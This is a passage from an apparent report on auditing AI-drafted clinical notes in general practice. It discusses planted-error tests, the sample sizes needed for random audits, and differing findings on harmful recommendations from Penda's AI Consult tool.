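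A supplier could reduce the danger by revealing the planted error when the GP pressed "approve", before the note was saved. It could also keep errors out of the drug and allergy lines, but the test would then miss the lines where checking matters most. The GP might still read the false detail aloud to the patient or act on it before approving the note. She might also assume that any strange sentence was a test and stop reporting real faults. Simulated consultations avoid the ethical problem, but she would know it was a test and would probably read more carefully than usual.

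### Random audit

An audit that compares randomly chosen notes with recordings looks for errors that are already there, so the patient faces no added risk.

The number of notes needed is larger than most people would guess. If 2% of notes are flawed, the chance that n notes are all sound is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one flawed note, that figure has to fall to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

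The auditor therefore has to review 149 notes. At ten minutes each, that is about 25 hours of work, or three notes a week for a year. If the auditor overlooks a quarter of the flawed notes, the number of notes to review rises to 199.

A GP who comes across one flawed note learns only that flawed notes exist. Measuring what share of errors GPs catch takes far more notes, so a regional buyer is better placed to do it than a single practice.

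The auditor's standards can matter even more than the number of notes reviewed. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports that a panel of trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. The tool or its users may have changed between the two reviews, but the panel may also have applied a stricter definition of harm.

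Nobody seems to have tested whether regular audits make clinicians read AI drafts more carefully. Penda's campaign suggests they could, if each clinician sees her own results and someone discusses them with her. It also suggests a practice should look at individual results as well as the average, because Penda's average improved while its least responsive clinicians were slipping back.
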